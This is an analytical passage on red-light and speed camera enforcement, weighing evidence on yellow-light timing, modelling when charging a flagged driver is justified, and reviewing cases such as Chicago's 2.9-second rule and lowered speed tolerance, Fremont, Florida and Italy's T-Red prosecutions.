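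Many state engineers disliked the guidance. The traffic engineering committee of AASHTO, the association of state transportation departments, asked ITE to rescind it and said it would advise its members not to adopt it. Georgia's state traffic engineer, Alan Davis, objected that the extended equation had not gone through a ballot or peer review. ITE also allows yellow lights of up to 7 seconds, one second longer than the federal manual recommends.

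Later evidence suggests that Järlström was right about the problem but that the full correction may be too large. In *Determining Yellow Change and Clearance Intervals for Left-Turning Phases*, Jerome, Liu and colleagues (2022) used data from connected vehicles and found that the extended equation overestimates the yellow that left turns need. In Phoenix, where left-turn yellows had been 3 seconds, researchers lengthened them in stages and saw large reductions in violations well before reaching the ITE values. They concluded that the older method from a 2012 national study, NCHRP Report 731, might be enough. But the stage that best matched the older method fell in the holiday season, when violations also dipped at the intersections whose timing had not changed, so the support for this conclusion is weaker than it looks.

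For a left turn on a 45 mph road, defensible yellow times range from about 4 to about 6 seconds. An auditor could fairly call 3 seconds too short there, but could not say by how much. A federal study of the question was scheduled to end in September 2026, and ITE intends to reconvene a committee once it is complete.

### How many violations a longer yellow removes

Phoenix also, in effect, tested posted against measured speed. For traffic going straight, its old yellow lights lasted as long as the formula gives for the speed limit. The new ones were timed for the limit plus 7 mph, which made them 0.4 to 0.6 seconds longer. Wu, Karimpour and Jalali Khalilabadi (2023), in *Investigating Road Users’ Compliance with Yellow and Clearance Time Intervals*, put sensors at twelve intersections and compared two-week periods.

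At some of the intersections, the city switched back and forth between the two timings. At one of these, 9.9 of every 1,000 vehicles ran the red light under the old timing and 6.0 under the new. The rate rose to 11.1 when the old timing returned and fell to 6.1 when the new one did. It's hard to think of anything besides the yellow that would have changed on the same schedule. At the three intersections that kept the longer yellow, the rate immediately fell by 48 to 56 percent, while the control sites showed no consistent change. Adding only 0.1 seconds had no clear effect.

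A cautious estimate from Chicago's data is that a 3.7-second yellow would have removed roughly 27 percent of violations if nobody had driven differently, since about that share of the violations in Mahmassani and colleagues' sample happened within 0.7 seconds of the light turning red. Their regression gives a far larger effect, associating a 4-second yellow with 108.8 fewer violations per camera per month, when the average camera recorded about 130. But fewer than half of all violations occurred in the first second of red, and the regression also associates the longer yellow with 22 fewer rolling right turns, which it should hardly affect. Only about eight cameras were on 4-second yellows, all presumably on faster streets, so the regression estimate probably reflects other differences between the sites.

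Chicago predicts that drivers would soon learn to use the extra time. *Effect of Yellow-Interval Timing on Red-Light-Violation Frequency at Urban Intersections* (Bonneson and Zimmerman, 2003) found that drivers do adapt, but that an extra 0.5 to 1.5 seconds still cut violations by at least half. *Time series analysis of resampled red-light violations to understand drivers’ adaptation* (Jalali Khalilabadi, Haule and Wu, 2026) followed three intersections in the Phoenix area for 496 days after the change and found no adaptation. Three intersections are a small sample, but Chicago should now support its prediction with evidence.

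Chicago is right that a longer yellow won't stop people who run red lights on purpose. *Reducing red light running through longer yellow signal timing* (Retting, Ferguson and Farmer, 2008) examined six approaches to two intersections in Philadelphia, where the yellow became about a second longer and cameras arrived some months later. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported that the longer yellow reduced violations by 36 percent and the cameras then reduced the remainder by 96 percent. That leaves two or three of every 100 original violations. A city that corrects the yellow before adding cameras can be more confident that the drivers it catches could have stopped.

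The effect on crashes is less certain. Warren estimated that an extra second would prevent 35 to 40 percent of them, but Colorado's transportation department cites a reduction of only 8 to 14 percent from retiming both the yellow and all-red intervals.

### Weighing a wrongful charge against a missed violation

The yellow formula doesn't help with rolling right turns, most of which aren't caused by a light changing unexpectedly. It doesn't help with phone detectors or insurance scores either. All three need a more general rule.

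Let p be the probability that a flagged event is a real violation. Charging the person has an expected cost to the public of (1 − p)Cw, where Cw is the cost of a wrongful charge. Letting the event go has an expected cost of pCm, where Cm is the cost of a missed violation. Charging is the better choice when

p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful charge is 19 times as bad as missing a real event, the threshold is 0.95, and 19 of every 20 events exactly at that threshold would be real.

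The ratio of 19 is a judgment about fairness that no measurement can produce, and an elected body should make that judgment openly before anyone tunes the system. Evidence can still help estimate the costs. If ticketing drivers in the first fractions of a second of red prevents hardly any crashes, Cm is close to zero there and almost no probability is high enough to justify a ticket. Cm can also vary by location. Srinivas Geedipally found that Chicago's cameras brought a benefit only at intersections with more than four injury crashes a year, according to Chicagoist's *Study Shows Red Light Cameras, Shorter Yellow Light Times May Cancel Out* (2014). A wrongly refused medical scan may harm someone's health, so a ratio that suits traffic fines should not carry over to insurance.

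A model's score usually differs from p, the probability that the event is a real violation. Events with a score of 0.95 might be real violations 99 percent of the time or 70 percent of the time, and the deployer can learn which only by checking a sample of them. The cut-off for sending a case to a human can be much lower than the one for charging, because looking at a photograph takes little time and harms nobody.

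### What a deployer that counts only money would do

A deployer interested purely in revenue would use a different rule. Let F be the fine, k the cost of handling a charge, q the chance that a wrongful charge is overturned, and R the penalty the deployer then pays on top of the refund. Assume that every other charge gets paid. The deployer gains by charging when

pF + (1 − p)[(1 − q)F − qR] > k

Suppose, for illustration, that the fine is $100, handling costs $20, one wrongful charge in twenty is overturned (q = 0.05) and there is no penalty. Charging is then profitable even when p is zero, because a ticket that is certainly wrong brings in $95 on average and costs $20 to handle. A q of 0.05 is plausible, since Chicago drivers contest only 2.7 percent of their tickets, though innocent drivers are presumably more likely to contest.

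A large enough penalty would bring this deployer back to the public's threshold of 0.95.

| Chance that a wrongful charge is overturned | Penalty needed for a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 5% | $31,900 |
| 25% | $6,300 |
| 50% | $3,100 |
| 100% | $1,500 |

These sums are so large because, at a threshold of 0.95, each wrongful charge comes with 19 good ones, which earn the deployer $80 apiece after handling. The wrongful charge has to cost the deployer $1,520 to cancel out those earnings. Making appeals easier greatly lowers the penalty needed, but even if every wrongful charge were overturned, the penalty would have to be 15 times the fine.

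Stopping a deployer from charging people it knows are innocent takes a much smaller penalty than getting it to care about the doubtful cases. To stop the knowing charges, a penalty of $1,500 is enough when q is 0.05, and $60 is enough when q is 0.5.

Reducing the deployer's share of the fine works better than raising the penalty. If the deployer kept only $21 of each fine, a good charge would earn it $1 after handling costs, and the penalty needed at a q of 0.05 would drop from $31,900 to $379.

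### Where the money-only model goes wrong

Real deployers have to consider the law as well as money. A city that knowingly sent out false tickets would be committing fraud, so p = 0 is a limiting case, not a forecast. The law can also fix a setting directly. California required intersections with red-light cameras to meet new minimum yellow times by August 2015, two years before all other intersections, according to a 2018 report to the California Traffic Control Devices Committee by a critic of cameras. Georgia and Ohio required an extra second of yellow wherever there was a camera, according to TheNewspaper, which campaigns against the cameras. Such laws work only for the settings that legislators think of. A minimum yellow time, for example, doesn't restrict a trigger speed or a score cut-off.

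Damage to a city's reputation could replace the penalty, but it would have to be very large. In the example with no penalty and a q of 0.05, each wrongful ticket would have to carry an extra expected cost of about $1,600. For 100,000 wrongful tickets, a scandal would have to cost the city about $160 million, even if exposure were certain, and a small drift is unlikely to be exposed.

Elections also put some pressure on a city. WBEZ reported that anger over red-light tickets in Florida led the state to lengthen its yellow lights. But voters dislike deserved fines as well as undeserved ones, so a mayor worried about losing votes may issue fewer tickets, as Italian mayors did before elections, without making the remaining ones more accurate.

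The model also assumes that the number of violations is fixed, but drivers respond to enforcement. By 2015, Chicago had about 24 more violations per camera each month in the first second of red, and 64 fewer later ones. A deployer that counted only money would see successful deterrence as a loss, and would get a larger share of its income from drivers caught at the very edge of the threshold.

Deterrence also makes a given score weaker evidence of an offence. Suppose a phone detector flags 90 percent of drivers who are holding a phone and 1 percent of those who are not. If one driver in ten holds a phone, about 9 percent of the flagged drivers are innocent. If the cameras reduce phone use to one driver in a hundred, about 52 percent of the flagged drivers are innocent. The city would have to retest the detector as drivers improved, and probably raise the cut-off, to keep its charges as reliable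 as they were at the start.

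## Testing the claim that yellow lights were shortened for money

A yellow light may be too short because engineers based its timing on the wrong speed decades ago, in which case nobody shortened it. To show that a city shortened its yellows for money, an accuser must prove that a setting changed, that the change produced the extra tickets, and that somebody made it for the revenue. In Chicago in 2014, there was good evidence of extra tickets and of a change to a setting other than the length of the yellow light, and it was easy to assume the motive was revenue.

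### The 2.9-second rule

In July 2014, the Chicago Tribune reported sudden spikes in tickets at some of the city's cameras. It found more than 13,000 questionable tickets at 12 intersections and blamed "faulty equipment, human tinkering or both". The mayor and city council members asked for a review. In October, the Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that the city had not altered its yellow lights to increase violations at these intersections.

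The investigators interviewed staff and read maintenance records. City electricians showed them the conflict monitor, a device that switches a signal to flashing red in all directions if a yellow falls below 2.7 seconds. The cameras cannot change the signals, and the contractor's staff could not get into the signal cabinets without the city's help. The investigators found no work orders showing that anyone had let the contractor's staff in around the time of the spikes. This is good evidence against tampering by the contractor but weaker evidence against tampering by the city, because the conflict monitor would not by itself stop an electrician from cutting a 4-second yellow to 3 seconds.

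The city had changed the rule for accepting violations. At its request, Redflex had rejected any event with a recorded yellow under 3.0 seconds. After Xerox took over, the city told it to accept yellows as short as 2.9 seconds. The new rule led to about 77,000 tickets, worth almost $8 million, according to CBS News' *Chicago's traffic lights make drivers see red faster*. The rule lasted about seven months. At its 2013 rate, the city would have issued about 330,000 tickets in that time, so these were nearly a quarter of the total. The ABA Journal's *Chicago generated 77,000 additional red-light tickets* wrongly attributes the tickets to shorter yellow lights in its headline, but its text correctly describes a lower threshold for issuing them.

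The city defended the rule on technical grounds. A National Electrical Manufacturers Association standard allows a timed interval to differ from its setting by up to 0.1 seconds, so a yellow light set to 3.0 seconds can last 2.9 and still meet the standard. Because Xerox's equipment dropped the digits after the first decimal place instead of rounding, a yellow recorded as 2.9 seconds could have lasted 2.999. Pete Scales, a city spokesman, said in Streetsblog Chicago's *Inspector General Issues a Reality Check on Trib's Red Light Cam Spin* that drivers could not perceive such small deviations.

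A better defense than either of these is that drivers ticketed after a 2.9-second yellow would have run the red even if the yellow had lasted the full 3.0 seconds. Chicago's grace period was then 0.1 seconds, so they had entered at least 3.0 seconds after the light turned yellow. The short yellow could have harmed only drivers who would have been within the grace period after a full yellow. In the sample that Mahmassani and colleagues studied, 8 to 11 percent of violations came in the 0.2 seconds after the grace period ended. Half of that share, for a 0.1-second shortfall, would be about 3,000 to 4,000 of the 77,000 tickets. The true number is probably lower, because many of the yellows must have been short by much less than 0.1 seconds.

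None of this explains why the city changed the rule. It cited a 2008 edition of the electrical standard, so the same tolerance was available for years while Redflex was rejecting these events. The new equipment might be the reason. If Redflex's system rounded its readings and the new one truncated them, a yellow of 2.96 seconds would have been recorded as 3.0 before the switch and 2.9 after it, and accepting 2.9 would have kept the results roughly the same. The number of events Redflex rejected each month for a short yellow would settle this. If it was close to zero, most of the 77,000 tickets would also have been issued under Redflex.

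The inspector general, Joseph Ferguson, said in a television interview that his office had seen no evidence of "intent to do anything nefarious or unfair", and that the ticketed drivers were still breaking the law. He still wanted "a hard 3.0 rule" to maintain public confidence. The city stopped processing the 2.9-second violations on September 22, after some hearing officers had begun dismissing them. It had never announced the change that allowed those tickets, and apparently had not documented the policy. The change was deliberate and had a plausible technical reason, but because the city kept the fines, its decision would be much easier to defend if it had written the reason down first.

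### The spikes at twelve intersections

The 2.9-second rule came too late to explain the spikes the Tribune had found, which went back as far as 2007. By October 2014 the city's transportation department had identified likely causes of the spikes at three of the twelve intersections.

The 2011 fault was on the southbound approach at 119th and Halsted, where the trigger speed fell from 15 mph to as low as 5 mph in late April. The 1,618 extra tickets over seven weeks came to about 31 a day. A Redflex technician did the monthly maintenance check on May 17, in the middle of this period, and noted no problem with the trigger speed, which was on the checklist. There is no surviving record of who reset it in June or why.

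At Kimball, Lincoln and McCormick, the spikes were the days when the equipment worked. The sensor in a right-turn lane was broken most of the time between September 2009 and March 2014. Redflex's technicians seem to have known, because they skipped that lane when they tested the others. The inspector general took the 32 violations a day that Xerox's equipment later recorded there, subtracted the 4 a day recorded under Redflex, and multiplied the difference by 1,623 days to get 45,444 missed violations. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because the 2.9-second rule was in effect during the months of Xerox's count and the right-turn arrow at that intersection had a 3-second yellow. But the old sensor recorded similar numbers on the days it worked, so most of the difference must be real.

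The third spike, at Halsted, Fullerton and Lincoln, lasted two days in August 2012, after something damaged a pole and left one set of signals hard to see. On August 3, the camera recorded 33 violations before a crew finished the repair at about 9:30 p.m., and one afterwards. With so little of the day left, that low count is weak evidence that the repair ended the spike, but the spike did end then. The department guesses that inattentive drivers missed the signal that was still working. If so, the tickets were hard to justify even though every setting was correct.

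The other nine spikes remain unexplained. Redflex had stored some of its maintenance records only on the computers at the intersections, and Xerox erased the hard drives so it could reuse the machines. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the program to increase violations, but could not rule it out without those records.

### What errors in both directions say about motive

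The city missed about 28 times as many tickets because of the broken sensor as it gained from the low trigger speed. A city adjusting its cameras for revenue would surely have repaired the sensor first, so the two faults together look more like neglect than an attempt to raise money.

This is weak evidence, because different people may have been responsible for the two faults, and carelessness in one place doesn't show that a change elsewhere was innocent. The contractor's incentives are better evidence. Redflex maintained the trigger speeds but was paid a flat fee, so it gained nothing from the extra tickets at 119th and Halsted. The city would have gained about $160,000 if everyone paid, which is tiny compared with the roughly $50 million a year the program brought in.

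The direction of errors becomes informative when there are many of them. If neglect is equally likely to help or hurt the city, ten errors caused by neglect would all favor the city about one time in a thousand. Neglect could easily produce two errors in opposite directions, but so could one deliberate change and one accident.

Which errors come to light also depends on how people find them. Drivers complain about tickets they should not have received, but not about tickets that never came. The Tribune was looking for spikes, and found the broken sensor only because the sensor occasionally worked. The city's staff had the opposite bias because they looked mainly at cameras that produced few tickets. Over the years, that habit would tend to remove the errors that lost money and leave the ones that made it, even without bad intent. Staff still missed the broken sensor, perhaps because they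 looked at totals for whole camera systems and the other lanes on that approach were still producing tickets.

### Short yellows that look like mistakes

The California State Auditor found in 2002 that the seven local governments it examined had generally followed the state's standards for yellow-light times. Cities that have broken such standards have often done so for mundane reasons.

San Mateo, California, set the yellow light on one approach to 3.4 seconds during a construction project, when the state minimum was 3.6. According to the City of San Mateo's *San Mateo Ceases Red Light Camera Program*, the error lasted from December 2018 to May 2019, and the city said it would dismiss or refund all 985 tickets. The error affected only one approach, the construction explains when it happened, and the city committed to full refunds, all of which point to a mistake. The city ended its camera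 program at the same time, but the reason it gave was that the safety benefits had leveled off.

Police in Union City, California, said in 2005 that a yellow light there had been too short since long before the cameras arrived, and that the city had no effective system for checking signal timing. If that is right, the light was not shortened to raise camera revenue. It still counts as threshold drift, because once the cameras were running, the city fined drivers because of an error it had not corrected.

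In Paradise Valley, Arizona, nearly 1,200 people got tickets in May and June of one year at a left-turn arrow with a short yellow. Phoenix New Times' *Red-Light Camera Problem in Paradise Valley Caught Quickly, Says Judge* reports that the town noticed the problem after one of the ticketed drivers sent officials a video of the light. The town refunded the fines, but 40 people had already spent eight hours in a defensive-driving class.

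An error in the camera can have the same effect as a short yellow and is much harder for a driver to film. Virginia law forbids a camera ticket in the first half second of red. Because of a programming error by Redflex, Alexandria's cameras did not apply this grace period from January 2016 to October 2019, and the city issued 4,709 tickets that it should not have, according to the City of Alexandria (2022). Redflex discovered the error itself, but only after more than three and a half years. The city played the error down by saying the wrongful tickets were 0.047 percent of all those it issued in the period. That would mean it issued about ten million tickets, or one million if the decimal point was misplaced, and neither is believable for a city of about 160,000 people.

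### Fremont and Florida

Fremont, California, is harder to classify because the city changed its explanation. California's new minimum yellow times, based on actual traffic speeds, took effect in August 2015, and tickets at Mowry Avenue and Farwell Drive then fell to an average of 54 a month. They averaged 280 a month from February to October 2016 and dropped again in November. At Mowry and Blacow Road, the average rose from 17 to 177 and then fell back, according to CBS News' *Fremont Red Light Cameras Seem To Have Mind Of Their Own*.

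Jim Lissner, who monitors red-light cameras as a hobby, obtained the city's timing charts. One gave the yellow as 4.7 seconds and had a line through it. Another gave 4.0 seconds, with a handwritten note dating the change to February 1, 2016. Hans Larsen, the public works director, said that student interns had made mistakes in the paperwork and that nobody had shortened the lights. He attributed the extra tickets to heavier traffic and a "rebound effect", in which drivers learn to use up a longer yellow. The ticket counts did not fit a rebound effect, because drivers would have adapted to a longer yellow gradually and would not all have stopped in November.

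In May 2017 the city admitted that it had cut both yellows to 4 seconds. KTVU's *Fremont offers red-light traffic-ticket rebates* (2017) reports that Larsen now said the city did this to coordinate the signals and improve traffic flow. The city also called the reduction inadvertent, which is hard to reconcile with Larsen's explanation. Larsen added that the tickets were legal because the minimum was 3.9 seconds. The standard formula gives 3.9 seconds for traffic at 40 mph and 4.7 for traffic at 50 mph, so a survey of speeds on Mowry Avenue would show which yellow was right.

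The city offered 672 drivers a rebate of $147 each, its share of the fine, or about $99,000 in all. The monthly averages imply about 3,500 extra tickets over the nine months, worth roughly $510,000 to the city if everyone had paid. Fremont therefore offered to return about a fifth of that amount. The change was deliberate and the first explanation was false, but neither fact proves that the city wanted the money, because officials also give false explanations to hide incompetence.

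Until 2011, Florida's statewide rule based the length of a yellow light on the speed limit or on a measure of how fast traffic was moving, "whichever is greater". The state transportation department then deleted those three words, according to Miami New Times' *Florida Secretly Shortened Yellow Light Times To Bust More Drivers*, and local governments could use the lower figure. The Tampa television station WTSP uncovered the change in 2013. Its investigation, reposted as Infowarrior's *FL shortens yellow light times, camera operators rejoice*, reported that the cameras had brought in more than $100 million the previous year, of which the state took 52.5 percent.

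James Walker of the National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, told WTSP he believed the department had acted deliberately to produce more tickets. The department replied that it had been tidying up the wording and matching federal guidelines. Techdirt's *Florida's Redlight Program Designed To Make Driving More Dangerous* reports that WTSP also found emails in which the department's engineers told local officials to cut yellow lights to the minimum length. The department's appeal to federal guidelines is weak. That April, a bill analysis for the Florida Legislature (2011) had pointed out that the federal manual left the length of a yellow light to "engineering practices".

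However, TheBlaze's *The sneaky change to yellow lights in Florida* (2013) notes that the department received none of the ticket money. An email urging shorter yellows is evidence that the department wanted them, but not that it wanted revenue. To show that, Walker would need a message that mentioned revenue, or proof that the engineers pressed for the minimum yellow time mainly where there were cameras.

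Florida later lengthened its yellows by up to half a second, according to Orange Observer's *Florida changes yellow light timing laws*. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the reason given was research showing that 15 percent of people take 1.33 seconds or longer to react, while the formula allows 1 second. The reversal suggests that the 2011 rule was poor engineering, but it doesn't show why the department adopted it.

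### The T-Red prosecutions in Italy

The most serious accusations come from Italy, where prosecutors pursued the people behind a red-light camera called T-Red. Press reports often conflate two accusations, one about the camera's approval and the other about how long the yellow light lasted.

In January 2009 police arrested Stefano Arrighetti, the engineer who designed the T-Red camera, in an inquiry that involved 108 other people. The Independent reported an allegation that his lights turned from amber to red in half the regulation time. VareseNews' *T-Red, arrestato il produttore* (2009) reports that he was accused of fraud in public supply for allegedly obtaining official approval for the camera but not for the rest of the hardware. A court later annulled his house arrest, and he gave a more mundane account of events to ITS International, a trade magazine. By August 2009 the authorities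 had released the first T-Red they had seized, in Pieve Emanuele, so it could return to service, according to VareseNews' *Dissequestrato il T-red di Pieve Emanuele* (2009).

The accusation about yellow lights concerned Segrate, a town near Milan. The financial police seized signal controllers there in October 2007 after a lawyer for fined drivers complained, according to VareseNews' *Multe ai cittadini, sotto sequestro i semafori di segrate* (2007). When the Milan prosecutor Alfredo Robledo closed his investigation, he accused 38 people of offenses including contract rigging in 35 municipalities. He alleged that Segrate had deliberately set its yellow to 4 seconds, that the cameras had no grace period, and that the town had wrongly collected more than €2.4 million. The companies received a percentage of the fines, according to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site.

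A 4-second yellow seems too long to be called a trap. It is a second longer than most yellows at Chicago's camera intersections, and the formula gives 4 seconds for traffic moving at about 41 mph (66 km/h). The prosecutor objected that drivers could not clear the intersection in that time, but the formula allows only enough time to reach it. His evidence on contracts looks stronger. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Semafori truccati in tutt'Italia per tartassare gli automobilisti*, an investigating judge wrote that road safety was not the alleged cartel's aim, and emails implicated some local officials.

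Segrate's mayor, Adriano Alessandrini, was among the defendants at the preliminary hearing in Milan. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the T-Red's manufacturer asked to join the case as an injured party, alongside drivers who had been fined. Proving intent from the Segrate case would require a final conviction that covers the yellow light. A prosecutor's charges or a conviction for rigging contracts would not be enough.

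### Which cases show intent

None of the evidence in these cases establishes that somebody shortened a yellow to make money.

| Case | Kind of drift | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| San Mateo | Error | City admitted it and identified the cause |
| Alexandria | Error | Contractor found it and the city confirmed it |
| Union City | Error older than the cameras | Rests on the police account |
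| Paradise Valley | Probably error | Town accepted a driver's video and paid refunds |
| Chicago, trigger speed | Probably error | Change is clear from the data, cause unknown |
| Chicago, 2.9-second rule | Deliberate, for a technical reason | City admitted the change, no evidence of a revenue motive |
| Fremont | Deliberate, for traffic flow | City admitted the change after denying it, motive disputed |
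| Florida | Deliberate change of rule | Change is documented, revenue motive alleged |
| Segrate | Deliberate, for revenue | Alleged by prosecutors |

New records could change the classifications in the two Chicago rows and the Fremont row. If Chicago's technical reason for the 2.9-second rule is correct, the rule change was not drift.

### How to test a suspected change

An auditor should find out what changed before asking why, starting with the settings log for the signal, the camera and the business rules, including the date of each change and who ordered it. If a contractor is about to leave, the deployer should first copy everything, including anything stored on roadside computers.

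Logs can be wrong, as Fremont said its charts were, so the auditor needs a measurement to check them against. Chicago's cameras record the length of the yellow with every event. If Fremont's did too, an auditor could have plotted those times by date and seen within minutes whether the yellow dropped from 4.7 seconds to 4.0 on February 1.

The next step is to compare event counts with ticket counts. Chicago's inspector general found that events rose along with violations during the spikes, so the cause had to be at the intersection, not with the reviewers. The 2.9-second rule should instead have increased the share of events accepted without changing the number of events.

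| Events recorded | Share accepted | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Yellow interval, trigger speed, traffic, driver behavior |
| Steady | Up | Business rules, reviewers |
| Up | Down | A trigger speed or sensor that picks up vehicles breaking no rule |

Heavier traffic is the usual innocent explanation for a spike in violations, and Chicago officials raised it early on. An auditor can test it by dividing violations by the number of vehicles. If 20,000 vehicles a day normally produce 10 violations, the rate is 0.5 per 1,000, and a street festival that raises traffic to 30,000 vehicles should produce about 15. If the camera records 40, the rate has risen to 1.3 per 1,000, and traffic alone can't explain the spike. The inspector general made this comparison wherever traffic counts had survived and found that the rate rose significantly during the spikes. A change in how people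 drive can also raise the rate, as it probably did at the damaged signal, so the auditor should also read the repair records and watch some of the video.

The details of extra violations usually indicate what caused them. A lower trigger speed adds slow vehicles, and a repaired sensor adds violations in one lane. Cutting a yellow by 0.7 seconds should add drivers who enter in the first 0.7 seconds of red, with little effect on those who enter three seconds late. A looser business rule adds tickets with values that never appeared before, such as a recorded yellow of 2.9 seconds. Two readings from the same camera can also differ for a good reason. One Chicago signal had a 4-second yellow for through traffic and a 3-second yellow arrow for right turns, and the Tribune reported that yellow times at the intersection fluctuated wildly between 3 and 4 seconds.

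Every chart should mark a change of contractor, because the equipment, the rules and the record-keeping may all change at once. In Chicago the handover was gradual. Xerox won the contract in October 2013 and took sole charge in February 2014, but the last Redflex system stayed in place until July, so an auditor could compare cameras that had already switched with those that had not. An even better test would be to apply the old rules to the events that the new contractor recorded, because any difference in tickets would then be due to the rules alone.

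Once the change is clear, the auditor can ask who ordered it, what reason they gave at the time and who earned more. The auditor can then check that reason against the timing of nearby signals without cameras. If Fremont shortened its yellows to coordinate traffic along Mowry Avenue, its records should contain a coordination plan for the whole road, including timing changes at intersections that had no cameras.

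## Telling a safety reason from a revenue reason when a speed threshold is lowered

If the radar is accurate, a lower speed tolerance fines only people who were over the limit, whereas a short yellow light can catch a driver who had no good option. Arguments about a lower tolerance are therefore usually about the city's motive, and extra revenue alone doesn't prove what that motive was.

A city that lowers its ticketing threshold from 10 mph over the limit to 6 should be able to say why 6 is better than 8. Officials often reply that any tolerance above the speed limit is a concession. LaToya Cantrell, as mayor of New Orleans, said she would allow no tolerance in school zones if it were up to her, according to WRNO's *Cantrell Unapologetic On Lowered Threshold For School Zone Speeding* (2019). WWL-TV reported that the law there allowed a ticket for any speed over 20 mph near a school. This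 is a good answer to people who call the tickets wrongful, but it doesn't explain the choice of 6, because a threshold of 6 mph over the limit is still a concession.

Safety depends on the speed at which tickets start. On an ordinary street, tickets start at 36 mph in both Chicago and New York, according to WBEZ's *Would lowering the citywide speed limit actually slow down Chicago drivers?*, because New York has a lower limit but a larger tolerance. Lowering the tolerance therefore works much like lowering the limit, and the same safety argument applies to both. A Chicago transportation official told a council committee that a pedestrian's odds of surviving are five times better at 25 mph than at speeds up to 35 mph.

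### Chicago goes from 10 mph to 6

Under Chicago's old tolerance, cameras recorded vehicles going 10 mph or more over the limit, according to the City of Chicago's *Automated Enforcement Program 2019 Annual Report*, although some sources put the tolerance at 11 mph. The fine was $35 at exactly 10 mph over and $100 from 11 mph. The city issued 105,762 tickets at exactly 10 mph over in 2019.

Chicago Mayor Lori Lightfoot had campaigned partly on ending what she called the city's "addiction" to fines and fees. In the fall of 2020, she proposed ticketing drivers at lower speeds, citing a rise in traffic deaths during the pandemic. The council approved the change as part of the 2021 budget, according to ProPublica's *Chicago’s Race-Neutral Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most*. The city began sending warnings in January 2021 and issuing $35 fines on March 1, starting at 6 mph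 over the limit, as Streetsblog Chicago's *New data shows Chicago’s speed cameras are effective in preventing traffic deaths* (2021) reported.

The table compares 2019, the last year before the pandemic, with 2022 and 2023, two full years under the new tolerance. The figures come from the City of Chicago's *Automated Enforcement Program 2022 Annual Report* and the reports for 2019 and 2023.

| Tickets | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
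|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket, no fine | 332,163 | 681,537 | 565,711 |
| $35 | 105,762 | 1,588,094 | 1,297,002 |
| $100 | 361,162 | 288,679 | 224,203 |
| Total reported by the city | 799,087 | 2,558,310 | 2,127,138 |

Tickets roughly tripled. WBEZ found a twelvefold jump in violations, from about 27,000 in February 2021 to 326,000 in March, but February is a poor baseline because it was a winter month during the pandemic. Fines on the 2022 tickets totaled $84.5 million, compared with $39.8 million for 2019, before late penalties.

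In July 2022 ProPublica reported that the city expected the lower tolerance to bring in $40 million to $45 million that year. The $35 tickets had a face value of $55.6 million, so the forecast was reasonable if about a quarter of that amount went unpaid. ABC7 Chicago reported that tickets for 6 to 10 mph over had made almost $121.7 million by April 2023. That figure is the number of tickets multiplied by the fine, so it is what the city charged and probably more than it collected.

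The budget became a reason to keep Chicago's lower speed tolerance, whatever the original reason for it. Alderman Anthony Beale called the change a cash grab and proposed reversing it. Illinois Policy's *Chicago’s speed cameras ticket 8X faster after limit drops to 6 mph* reports that Alderman Tom Tunney had suggested 8 mph as a compromise but expected the objection "that's $20 million less for the budget". Beale's measure failed in July 2022 by 26 votes to 18.

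### What the crash evidence covers

The best evidence on Chicago's speed cameras comes from *Red-Light and Speed Cameras* (Sutton and Tilahun, 2022), a study by two University of Illinois Chicago researchers whom the city hired. They compared crashes within 250 meters of 101 cameras in 2010–2012, before installation, with those in 2015–2017. They used the Empirical Bayes method, which estimates how many crashes a site would have had without a camera from its own record and that of similar roads. This estimate is needed because cities tend to put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, and at some of those sites crashes would have fallen anyway.

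Fatal and severe-injury crashes were 15 percent (36 crashes) below the expected number, and all injury and fatal crashes together were 12 percent (204 crashes) below it. About 70 percent of the sites improved, but ProPublica noted that crashes increased markedly at 16. Sutton and Tilahun also found little relationship between how many tickets a camera issued and how much it improved safety.

City officials cited this study in defense of the 6 mph tolerance, but all of its data come from the years when tickets started at 10 mph over the limit. The study is evidence for having cameras, but to justify the lower tolerance, the city needed evidence that going from 10 to 6 prevented more crashes.

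The city did have some evidence that fast driving declined. It told ABC7 Chicago that tickets for 11 mph or more over the limit fell by 15 percent in the first year. Annual counts of $100 tickets, the fine at those speeds, were also 20 percent lower in 2022 than in 2019. The true drop in fast driving was probably larger, because each license plate gets one free ticket. Drivers now often use it up on a slower offense, so a larger share of fast offenses carry a fine.

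Average speeds are less convincing. The city reported averages near its cameras of 23.35 mph in 2019, 20.99 in 2022 and 23.45 in 2023, so the apparent improvement was gone a year later. Each figure comes from roughly the last two weeks of December, when snow or holiday traffic could easily change it.

The crash counts support the city's safety reason a little more. According to the City of Chicago, fatal and injury crashes fell 11 percent near speed cameras between 2012–2013 and 2021–2022, while they rose 19 percent citywide. In the 2019 report, which used crashes up to 2018, they had risen 1 percent near cameras and the same 19 percent citywide. The gap widened from 18 percentage points to 30 around the time the tolerance changed. The pandemic also came between the two measurements, and this was not a controlled study, but a wider gap is what we would expect if the lower tolerance reduced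 crashes.

WBEZ first reported that the program had not improved safety but later corrected the article, as Planetizen noted. The article had cited a rise in citywide traffic deaths from 151 in 2020 to 173 in 2021. Citywide deaths are a poor test of speed cameras because only 11 of 139 deaths in 2020 happened near a camera, by the count in Tucker's *UIC Study Shows Little Relationship Between Chicago Speed Cameras' Safety Impact*.

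### Who pays the fines

Sutton and Tilahun also studied about 2.7 million red-light and speed camera tickets that the city issued to residents between 2016 and 2019. Households in mostly Black neighborhoods received the most, followed by those in mostly Latino ones, although neither group had significantly more cameras nearby. Low-income residents incurred late fees on 46 percent of their tickets, compared with 17 percent for upper-income residents.

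A later study, with researchers from the same university, used cellphone location data to estimate who was driving on each street. Where half the drivers were white, white drivers accounted for just under half of camera tickets but fewer than 20 percent of police stops, according to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police*. The cameras seem to ticket drivers roughly in proportion to who uses the street, so the disparity must come largely from where the cameras are and how those streets are built. ProPublica found that wide streets with many lanes, which encourage speeding, were more common in Black and Latino areas.

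A city that lowers its speed tolerance with weak evidence of a safety benefit takes a bigger risk if the people fined are those who can least afford it. That doesn't show whether the city's motive is safety or revenue.

### Chicago up to 2026

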